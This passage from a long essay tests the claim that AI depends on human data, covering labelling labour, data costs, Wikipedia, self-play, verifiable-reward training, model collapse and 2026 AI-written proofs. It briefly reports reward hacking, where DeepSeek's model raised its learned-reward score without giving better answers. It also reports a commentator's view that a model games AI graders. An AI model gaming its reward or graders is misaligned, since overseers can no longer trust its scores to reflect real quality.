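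Much of the paid labelling happens in low-wage countries. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, and Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describe underpaid Kenyans who train AI systems. These workers have formed a Data Labelers Association to press for better treatment. Koebler adds that some of them work behind sex chatbots. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers in Kenya want someone held accountable for conditions they call exploitative.

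The best-known employer in this trade was Sama, which labelled data in Nairobi for Meta and OpenAI. In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that its workers took home less than $2 an hour for reading violent and abusive text on OpenAI's behalf. In April 2026 Sama lost a contract with Meta and announced 1,108 layoffs, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors reported in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). A company can fail because of lawsuits and a lost client while the work moves elsewhere, so Sama's liquidation does not show that machines no longer need labellers.

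After pretraining, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write the replies a helpful assistant would give, and the model trained on those replies. Other workers then compared the model's answers and marked the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers it scored highly.

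Americans do this work too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on accounts from US data workers, who complained of low wages, unpaid training, unpaid waiting between tasks and unclear standards for judging their work. They had no mental health protection, though they valued the flexible hours. A union has a reason to collect complaints, so the report is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

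The work that has grown fastest recently is building tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its output. In programming, a computer can produce the score by running tests on the code. Legal memos and advertisements have no such tests, so companies pay professionals to write scoring guides, called rubrics. A hypothetical rubric for a letter disputing a bill might give three points for citing the right clause of the contract and one for a polite tone, and subtract two for a made-up fact. The model writes many such letters, a program scores them against the rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write letters like the ones that scored well.

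凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, includes an account of this sort of work from "Katya", a former freelance journalist. She had moved into marketing but says she lost that job because of ChatGPT. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, then recruited her through an interview with an AI. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. She liked the work and thought the pay was good, but Mercor halted the project two days after she started and then cancelled it.

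Pay for this kind of work varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reported that on 4 December 2026, advertised rates for Americans in law, medicine and finance ran from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are only offers, and workers stop earning these rates if their project disappears. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor actually pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total. That is about $133 each, or three hours' work at the $45 an hour in the advertisement that first attracted Katya. Many of the people doing the better-paid work have been pushed into it. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people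 with full-time jobs who need a second income, and graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

People keep correcting a model after its release. For her next Mercor project, Katya graded a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone. The users supplied half of that material without pay.

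### How many hours?

We can roughly estimate how much work it took to write the text in a training set. In 2024, the developers of leading open-weight models reported training sets of about 15 trillion tokens. English averages roughly three quarters of a word per token, so this is 11.25 trillion words. Kandpal and Raffel assume that people write 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour. At that rate, the writing would take 6.25 billion hours, or about three million people working full time for a year. Paying them $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, would cost $24 billion.

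The estimate assumes thirty words a minute, which is typing speed and leaves no time to think. By the same method, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. But the web is also full of copied pages and program-generated text that nobody spent hours writing. The estimate could be several times too high or, more likely, several times too low.

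*A Stargate for Data*, a 2026 blog post by willdepue arguing that AI companies will soon run short of data, estimates that they spend about $7 billion a year on outside data vendors. One vendor, Mercor, pays contractors roughly $1.5 billion a year and has a rumoured revenue of $2 billion. If vendors in general pass 70 percent on to workers, the workers receive $4.9 billion a year. That pays for 98 million hours of work at an average of $50 an hour, or 490 million if most of the work goes to poorer countries and the average is $10. On these assumptions, the text in a single training set took between 13 and 64 times as many hours as vendors' workers now put in over a year for all AI companies together.

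The amount of unpaid work is therefore much larger, as Lanier and Weyl would expect. But the comparison sets decades of writing against one year of annotation, and companies can reuse the same text for every new model, while they have to keep buying annotation. If spending on data passes $100 billion a year by 2030, as willdepue predicts, it would buy 1.4 billion hours a year even at $50 an hour, and the total paid hours would overtake the 6.25 billion unpaid hours in under five years. But willdepue also thinks data companies are an excellent investment, so the forecast may be too high.

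Kandpal and Raffel made estimates like this one for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and concluded that commissioning the text from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Their figure is a fair measure of the labour. It is a weaker measure of what the text is worth to a company, because no company would commission trillions of words of forum posts at that price. It would order far less text and choose it more carefully.

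In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies and found it was 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train that year's leading models. They acknowledge that they counted only each model's final training run, not the research that came before it. The research group Epoch AI, citing press reports, says Anthropic alone spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. That computing cost is more than half of what willdepue thinks the whole industry pays data vendors. Human work is a large expense in building these systems, but it is probably not the largest once research is included.

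### The translators

Lanier and Weyl didn't have these figures in 2020. Lanier's evidence was older, and his favourite example was translation. He recalled in 2014 that researchers had spent three decades trying and failing to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries and some grammar rules. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by collecting a huge number of documents that people had already translated and having a program match new sentences to them phrase by phrase. Because slang and the news change, Lanier said, the companies have to scrape fresh examples every day from millions of translators, who don't know about it and see their pay falling.

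Lanier thinks translators are "the opposite of a buggy whip" because translation software still needs them. In their case, he rejects the comparison economists often make between workers displaced by technology and the makers of buggy whips, who lost their trade when cars replaced carriages and nobody needed whips any more.

He was right that nobody paid the translators for their examples. His point about need holds up less well now. A language model learns to translate from ordinary text in many languages, along with any translations mixed in, so the translators' contribution is no longer separate from everyone else's. The model still has to learn new slang from people, but they can be anyone who uses it online.

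### Wikipedia and the search engines

Lanier and Weyl also write that without Wikipedia "the value of search engines would plummet". They cite "recent research" without naming it, but two studies fit the description.

One was an experiment. McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, recruited 22 people from a university community, who installed a browser extension on their own computers for two to three weeks. In one condition the extension silently deleted everything from Wikipedia on Google's results pages. In another it deleted only the boxes of facts that drew on Wikipedia, and in the control condition it merely slowed the page by the same fraction of a second. With Wikipedia present, people clicked on a result in 26 percent of searches; without it, in 14 percent. Search companies watch this number closely, because people who click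 on nothing have usually not found what they wanted. (Some have, if the page itself answers the question.)

The experiment couldn't measure how often Google shows Wikipedia. Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines*. They ran six types of query, with ten to twenty queries of each type, and recorded the first page of results. Wikipedia was on more than 80 percent of the pages for trending and controversial topics, and on more than 20 percent even for the types where it appeared least. No other website appeared nearly as often. The results included little other content from volunteers. Google showed plenty of tweets, for instance, but nearly all of them came from companies or politicians.

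A month after the essay, Vincent and Hecht (2020), in *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, extended the count to Bing and DuckDuckGo and to mobile phones, using 432 queries. Wikipedia appeared on 81 to 84 percent of pages for the most common queries, 67 to 72 percent for trending ones and 16 to 54 percent for medical ones. The figure for the most common queries is less impressive than it looks, because the top query was "facebook", and most people who type that want to go to Facebook.

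"Plummet" is a fair word for the fall in clicks, but it is harder to say whether search engines would lose as much value. The extension removed Wikipedia all at once, whereas Google would have had time to look for substitutes. Yet McMahon and colleagues also had reason to call their result a lower bound, because Google also used Wikipedia to rank other pages, and the extension couldn't undo that.

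They also worried that Google could harm Wikipedia. Sixty percent of the fact boxes their participants saw contained material from Wikipedia, and people who read the box had less reason to visit the site. With fewer visitors, Wikipedia could lose editors and donors and its articles could get worse, which would leave Google with worse material.

Google now puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its search results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) measured the effect on Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. They compared visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the German and French versions, because Google introduced the feature in the United States in May 2024 and only later in Germany and France. Visits to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, or about 100 million a month.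 That is around 1 percent of Wikipedia's total traffic, which is over 130 billion page views a year. The effect on people who saw an AI answer must be larger, since only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed the answers for only some searches.

Other sites have fared differently. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with Google and gets many links from AI Overviews, gained comments and commenters. Research on Wikipedia found only weak evidence that people edit less. So far, models are drawing readers away from some of the sites they were trained on, and are also drawing contributors away from Stack Overflow.

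### Fewer examples, better chosen

Lanier and Weyl's last piece of evidence comes from machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples for a learning program. They say people who choose examples carefully can train a system "at far lower costs".

Suppose, for example, that a program must learn a cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.001, with everything below the cutoff labeled "no" and everything above it "yes". If the examples are drawn at random, the program needs on the order of a thousand before two fall close enough on either side of the cutoff. If it can choose which points to have labeled, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in about ten. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) explains that a teacher who already knows the cutoff needs only two examples, a "no" 0.0005 below it and a "yes" 0.0005 above, because the cutoff must lie between them.

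However, this teacher already knows the answer. If people could write down exactly what they wanted, they could program it and skip the teaching. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a more realistic teacher, who knows what information to pull out of a web page and can point to good examples of it, but couldn't turn that knowledge into a formula. This teacher has to choose the best examples that a fixed budget allows, and the saving will be smaller than in the textbook case.

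*Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), a position paper from Microsoft, argues for making this kind of teaching possible for people with no training in machine learning. It describes how a typical project went wrong. Someone would write guidelines, send out 50,000 examples for labelling, and then discover that the guidelines were mistaken. A person labelling web pages about gardening might decide halfway through that botanical gardens don't count, and would have to relabel everything. If they had put botanical gardens in a subcategory from the start, they could have moved the whole subcategory in one step. The advice is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how much work it would save.

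Later projects fit the idea better. Zhu and Kang describe SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions in everyday language into database queries about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It needed 600 high-quality examples and $360 of computing. They estimate that people would have charged about $60,000 to write those examples.

Careful teaching makes each contributor more valuable, which is why Lanier and Weyl like it, but it also means that a company needs fewer contributors. Willdepue sees the market shifting from unskilled labelling to specialist work. The $400 an hour that a specialist earns does not help the labeller in Nairobi.

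### The scholar's debt

Someone who accepts all of this could still object that the human work is in the past. A scholar couldn't have become one without teachers, but would go on working if they all retired tomorrow. In the same way, a model trained on Wikipedia would still run if Wikipedia closed.

That reply is correct about pretraining text but less convincing about the paid work. AI companies spend large sums on this work, and more each year, so their models presumably still have something to learn from it. But the spending shows only that people's work currently helps to improve the next model, not whether models could improve without it.

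The analogy also supports Lanier and Weyl in one respect. We don't think a scholar's independence cancels their debt to their teachers. A decent scholar credits them in the acknowledgements, and somebody paid them for teaching. The claim about labour is about that sort of recognition.

### Who can see the work?

People indisputably do this work, but whether it is hidden depends on who is looking. Anyone who reads the business news can easily see that people train AI. On one December day, AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open positions that stated an hourly rate. Data companies advertise their experts' qualifications, and Mercor's $10 billion valuation made its three founders the youngest self-made billionaires in the world.

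The individual workers are much harder to identify. Katya never learned whose model she was training, because her managers spoke only of "the client". Like most workers in the same feature, she asked for a false name in case of retaliation. Kandpal and Raffel point out that most web pages carry no author's name that a program could read, so a company that wanted to credit the writers in its training data would not know who most of them were.

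Lanier and Weyl blame this on the idea of AI, which makes a machine look self-sufficient. That idea may well contribute, but there are also ordinary commercial reasons. Companies keep their data secret because, as willdepue argues, it is becoming their main advantage over rivals. They also hire workers through contractors, as clothing brands do, and most shoppers couldn't name the person who sewed their shirt, even though they know someone did. The labour claim is therefore right about the work and the workers' anonymity, but it overstates the ideology's role.

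## Can AI get better without new human data?

In their WIRED essay, Lanier and Weyl anticipate the objection that AI "is starting to train itself, without people". They reply that AI can do without human data only on problems "defined precisely, not statistically, or based on ongoing measures of reality", such as board games like chess and "certain scientific and math problems". They call these problems "rare and not representative of real-world problems". This reply is the most testable form of their claim that AI depends on human data.

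This reply contains a rule about which problems a machine can learn to solve without people and an estimate of how common those problems are. The rule could be right even if the estimate is badly wrong.

The rule is also ambiguous, because the phrase about "ongoing measures of reality" can attach to either half of the sentence. Lanier and Weyl probably mean that a problem falls outside the exception if it has to be defined by statistics or by continuing measurement. But a reader could also take measurement as a second way to qualify for the exception. The exception would then cover a program that learned to run a greenhouse from its thermometers and harvests, and the class would no longer be narrow. The word "narrow" favours the first reading, which is the one tested here.

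### Self-play

Chess was a safe example to concede in 2020, because DeepMind had already built a program that learned it without seeing a single human game. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the program, AlphaZero, started with the rules and a neural network whose numbers were random. It then repeated this cycle:

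1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a prediction of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
2. A search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations. Because it looks ahead, it usually ends with better move probabilities than the network's first guess.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game is over, and the rules determine the result.
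4. Training adjusts the network so that its prediction moves towards the actual result and its move probabilities move towards those of the search.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Training reduces (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters, where z is the game's result, v is the predicted result, π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's. If the network predicted 0.6, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 after a loss and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 after a draw. The network learns to imitate the search's slightly better move probabilities, and the improved network then makes the next search better.

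After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions using features grandmasters had helped design. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also found the twelve most popular human openings by itself. Human knowledge of the game was unnecessary in this case, although people still wrote the rules and the learning algorithm, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games.

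AlphaZero's method needs a simulator that can play out any move exactly and score the ending, and nobody has one for running a hospital. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton similarly write that programs of this type never moved from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined ones. Their claim is very close to Lanier and Weyl's rule, although Silver and Sutton are two of the best-known advocates of machines that teach themselves.

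### Answers that a computer can check

Language models changed this, because they can attempt almost any problem people can put into words. A developer now needs only a question and an automatic way to check the final answer, rather than a simulation of the whole task.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-documented example. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a simple automatic check compared the final number with the correct one or ran the program against test cases. No person graded the reasoning or showed the model how to reason.

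Each answer's score was then compared with the others in its group: subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and each earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the first group and less likely to write answers like the second. (The real scoring also gave points for the format of the answer.)

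The result was a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, its accuracy rose during training from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. When the team had it answer each problem repeatedly and took the most common answer, it reached 86.7 percent, well above the average human contestant. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and go back over mistakes. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem, so the rule graded about 5.3 million answers.

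So a model can get much better without new human solutions, but R1-Zero had many old ones to start from. Guo and colleagues say that the base model learned from plain web pages and e-books, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and that this is why it could produce plausible attempts for the training to select from. Under the scoring formula, if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that had never read any mathematics would get almost every problem wrong in this way, so it would hardly improve. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's starting point came partly from another company's models.

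DeepSeek later used human input again, mainly to make the model's output easier to read. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same passage, and its reasoning was hard to follow. The company added several thousand examples in a more conversational style, and the score on the mathematics contest fell to 59.0 percent. Further training brought the final model, R1, to 79.8 percent.

Training on checkable problems helped much less with other tasks. One stage of it raised R1's math contest score from 59.0 to 74.0 percent. During the same stage, R1's score on one test of general helpfulness rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and its score on another fell from 77.0 to 73.2. These figures give little support to the idea that skill in mathematics spreads by itself to advice and prose, though they come from one model nearly two years ago.

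DeepSeek then tried to automate the vaguer part too. It had an earlier AI model compare pairs of answers to ordinary questions, kept 66,000 clear preferences, and trained a second program to predict them. With that program supplying rewards, the two helpfulness scores rose to 87.6 and 92.3. But AI models also grade those two tests, so the gain partly reflects how well the model had learned to write answers that other AI models prefer. DeepSeek used this reward for only the last 400 steps of training, because over longer runs the model found ways to raise its score without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. Guo and colleagues conclude that for tasks such as writing, which lack a reliable reward, scaling up this kind of training "remains an open challenge".

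Whether AI can get better at a problem without new human data depends less on whether the problem "can be defined precisely," as Lanier and Weyl put it, than on whether there is a test of solutions that is quick to run and hard to cheat. Many practical problems outside games and mathematics have such a test. For example, if a program converts a bank's old records to a new format, a computer can check whether the totals match.

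### Learning from the world

Silver and Sutton think the boundary can move much further. Both have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, the approach they recommend, and Sutton wrote its standard textbook with Andrew Barto. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human text good enough to improve a strong model. They also argue that if a person scores each proposal before anyone tries it, a program can't learn a strategy that the person underrates.

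The paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded rewards", signals that come from an action's consequences. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a program looking for stronger materials from measurements of strength. The paper's best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

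They support this with a thought experiment. A program that had learned only from people's reasoning 5,000 years ago might explain the physical world by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Neither program could have got further by imitation. People got further because they ran experiments, and a machine would have to do the same.

This is a good argument against the idea that human writing is the ultimate source of all knowledge. People learned much of what they wrote by observing the world, and a machine with instruments could observe it too. The argument is weaker as a prediction. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, which gives exact, instant feedback. Heart rates are noisy, and a person can lower theirs in unhealthy ways. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs lengthy trials, and they expect such delays to slow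 machines down.

Their scheme also involves people more than its name suggests. One of their grounded rewards is a user's report of whether a cake tasted good. They want each user to set the goal and to correct the program when it picks the wrong signals, so that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". Lanier and Weyl could accept almost all of this and point out that the program still needs a person to taste the cake. But the human contribution is then a few words of feedback from a customer, whereas Lanier and Weyl had millions of contributors in mind.

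### Training on machine-written text

Developers also use synthetic data, training material written by a program. A large model can write worked solutions for a smaller one to imitate, as DeepSeek's did, or turn a manual into questions and answers. If this worked without limit, a company could train its models on their own output instead of text from the web.

The best-known warning came from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappeared first, because a model that slightly underestimates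 how often something rare occurs will seldom generate it, so it appears even less often in the next model's training data.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a statistician measures 100 people whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The calculated average will typically be off by 10/√100, or 1 centimetre. The statistician then throws the measurements away, invents 100 heights scattered around that average, and calculates a new one. Each time this is repeated, it adds a new error of about 1 centimetre. Independent errors add up by their squares, so after 100 rounds the average is typically off by √100 × 1, or 10 centimetres.

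If the statistician instead keeps all the old heights and adds the new ones, the typical error stays below 1.3 centimetres however long the process continues. In round n the new batch is only one nth of the pool, so it shifts the average by about 1/n centimetres. The squares of these shifts add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, and the typical error is the square root of that sum.

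Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same limit for a standard method of fitting lines to data. They also trained language models on children's stories, and found that quality declined when each generation's text replaced the earlier text, but not when it was added to it. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves seen only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Collapse is real, but the procedure that causes it is unusual, because no company has a reason to delete the human text it already owns. The web is closer to the case where text accumulates, since machine text is being added to the human text already there.

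But keeping the old data only prevents decline. The statistician's error never falls below the original centimetre, because invented heights contain no information about actual people. To improve, a model needs an outside source of feedback, such as a proof checker that rejects bad proofs, a test that a program can fail, or a person who picks the better answer. The millions of answers that R1-Zero wrote helped it only because they were graded. Silver and Sutton add that any fixed method of generating synthetic data soon becomes too easy for an improving model.

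### Mathematics and software in late 2026

The most famous recent results come from the area where checking is most reliable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

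The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists their checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the files, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

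Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up every product that can be made by multiplying one number from each row and column. A 20 by 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. In the determinant, half of the products get a minus sign, which allows a shortcut of a few thousand steps. In the permanent, every product keeps a plus sign, and the new proofs show that with any method using only additions and multiplications, the number of steps explodes as the grid grows. These proofs also have Lean versions.

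Both results show that a model trained on what people have written can produce proofs that nobody had written, so its output isn't limited to what people already know. They don't refute Lanier and Weyl's rule, which allowed for mathematics. They also don't show that a model can train without new human data, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish what their models learned from.

People still contributed to the Riemann proof. It draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to a mathematician quoted in *Quanta Magazine*, and Alpöge guided the work for months. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that *Quanta* contrasts the proof with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are less famous, but they are better evidence that AI can work independently.

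The estimate that such problems are "rare" has held up less well than the rule. Software is the most important addition. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Specialists had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, seL4. Unlike board games, these libraries are ordinary parts of programs that people use. Even so, each proof covers only the property somebody chose to state, for instance that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a given size.

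AI has made similar progress in physics. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert up to a day or so. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the final answers right, at under $3 a problem. The people who set the test needed to know the answers, so it measures skill at hard exercises more than discovery. Still, the category of "certain scientific and math problems" is now much larger than it sounded in 2020.

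One result goes beyond the exception as Lanier and Weyl worded it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

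Nobody can define deception as exactly as checkmate, but the agents still improved against public benchmarks that measure it statistically. So a decent measurement can be enough without a precise definition. However, people designed the benchmarks, just as they write the scoring guides for legal memos, and a benchmark can miss what its designers cared about. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a held-out benchmark and simulated conversations, and the improvements mostly carried over.

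### Where nothing can check the answer

If the essay's rule is right, models should do worst on tasks where good judgement is the only standard. Research is a convenient place to check this, because the same field includes both these tasks and tasks with other standards.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and estimated that another expert would pick the same proposal as them 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time.

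With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is hard to distinguish from the 50 percent that guessing would give.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the model wrote very little before deciding and couldn't search the web. Effort does seem to matter, since Fable 5 scored only 48 percent on its lowest setting. Another limit is that the test defines human preference as the correct answer, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for it.

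*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using later events. It gave six models the literature in four research areas as it stood in 2025, then compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals shared broad tasks and methods with the human papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who judged proposals without knowing where they came from gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which is evidence against the idea that the models had found good ideas people had missed.

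In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses of "experimental research taste", in which AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds a human expert baseline. This is compatible with their result if those analyses mainly reward well-designed experiments. Models would then be good at choosing how to investigate a question, which later results can check, but worse at judging whether the question is worth asking.

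Models show a similar weakness in office work. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains of a possibly related problem in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, but it is what one would expect from a model trained heavily on automatic scores.

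All this supports Lanier and Weyl's rule as a description of 2026, but gives less support to the word "mirage". A weak score shows that models lack some skill, but not that only more human data could supply it. Models were also poor at mathematics until developers found a way to check their answers at scale. But no one has found such a check for the worth of a research question, and the companies' growing spending on people's judgements suggests that they don't expect one soon.

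Some questions may have no answer independent of what people want. Unlike the validity of a proof, whether a joke is funny or a school is teaching the right things depends at least partly on people's preferences. A machine might learn to predict people's answers very well, but it would need new data from them when those answers changed. For these questions, the claim that AI depends on human data is close to true by definition. It is also at its weakest here as an objection to the view that machines will take over most work, because a company can learn what its customers want from what they buy.

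### One mind against all the world's computers

Lanier and Weyl make another technical argument. They say that estimates, which they don't cite, suggest a single human mind has more computing capacity than all the world's computers combined. They see little prospect of this changing soon, because Moore's law is ending.

No one knows how to count the brain's operations, so estimates depend on how much of its biology researchers treat as computation. Joseph Carlsmith surveyed the main methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One starts with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second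 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

Estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain in detail are higher. Anders Sandberg, who had answered Lanier's manifesto in 2000, wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They estimated that simulating neurons firing would take 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that also simulating the electrical behaviour of each cell's parts would take 10²².

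Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI. Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of all Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2024 at around 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, and found that it had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, the total at the start of 2020, shortly before the essay appeared, would have been about 6 × 10¹⁹.

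| Operations per second in one brain | Brains matched by one H100 | By Nvidia chips, start of 2020 | By Nvidia chips, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low figure) | 100 | 6 million | 400 million |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 1 | 60,000 | 4 million |
| 10¹⁸ (neurons firing) | 0.001 | 60 | 4,000 |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith's high figure) | 0.000001 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 10²² (detailed electrical simulation) | 0.0000001 | 0.006 | 0.4 |

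The columns for 2020 and 2024 understate the world total because they leave out phones, laptops and every other company's chips. They also overstate how much computing the included chips do, since chips seldom run at full speed. Both errors are far smaller than the uncertainty about the brain, which covers nine rows of zeros.

Lanier and Weyl's statement was therefore true in 2020 only if matching a mind takes something like a detailed physical simulation. On the central estimate, it was wrong by a factor of tens of thousands. It would have been doubtful even in 2007. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second that year, and compared this with a maximum of about 10¹⁷ nerve impulses a second in one brain.

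The forecast was less accurate than the comparison. Nvidia's total grew about 65-fold in the five years after the start of 2020, regardless of what happened to Moore's law, because companies bought far more chips and Nvidia designed them for the arithmetic that neural networks use. Kurzweil, by contrast, was too optimistic. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match a brain by 2020, but an H100, which just about does so on Carlsmith's central estimate, sold for around $30,000 several years later.

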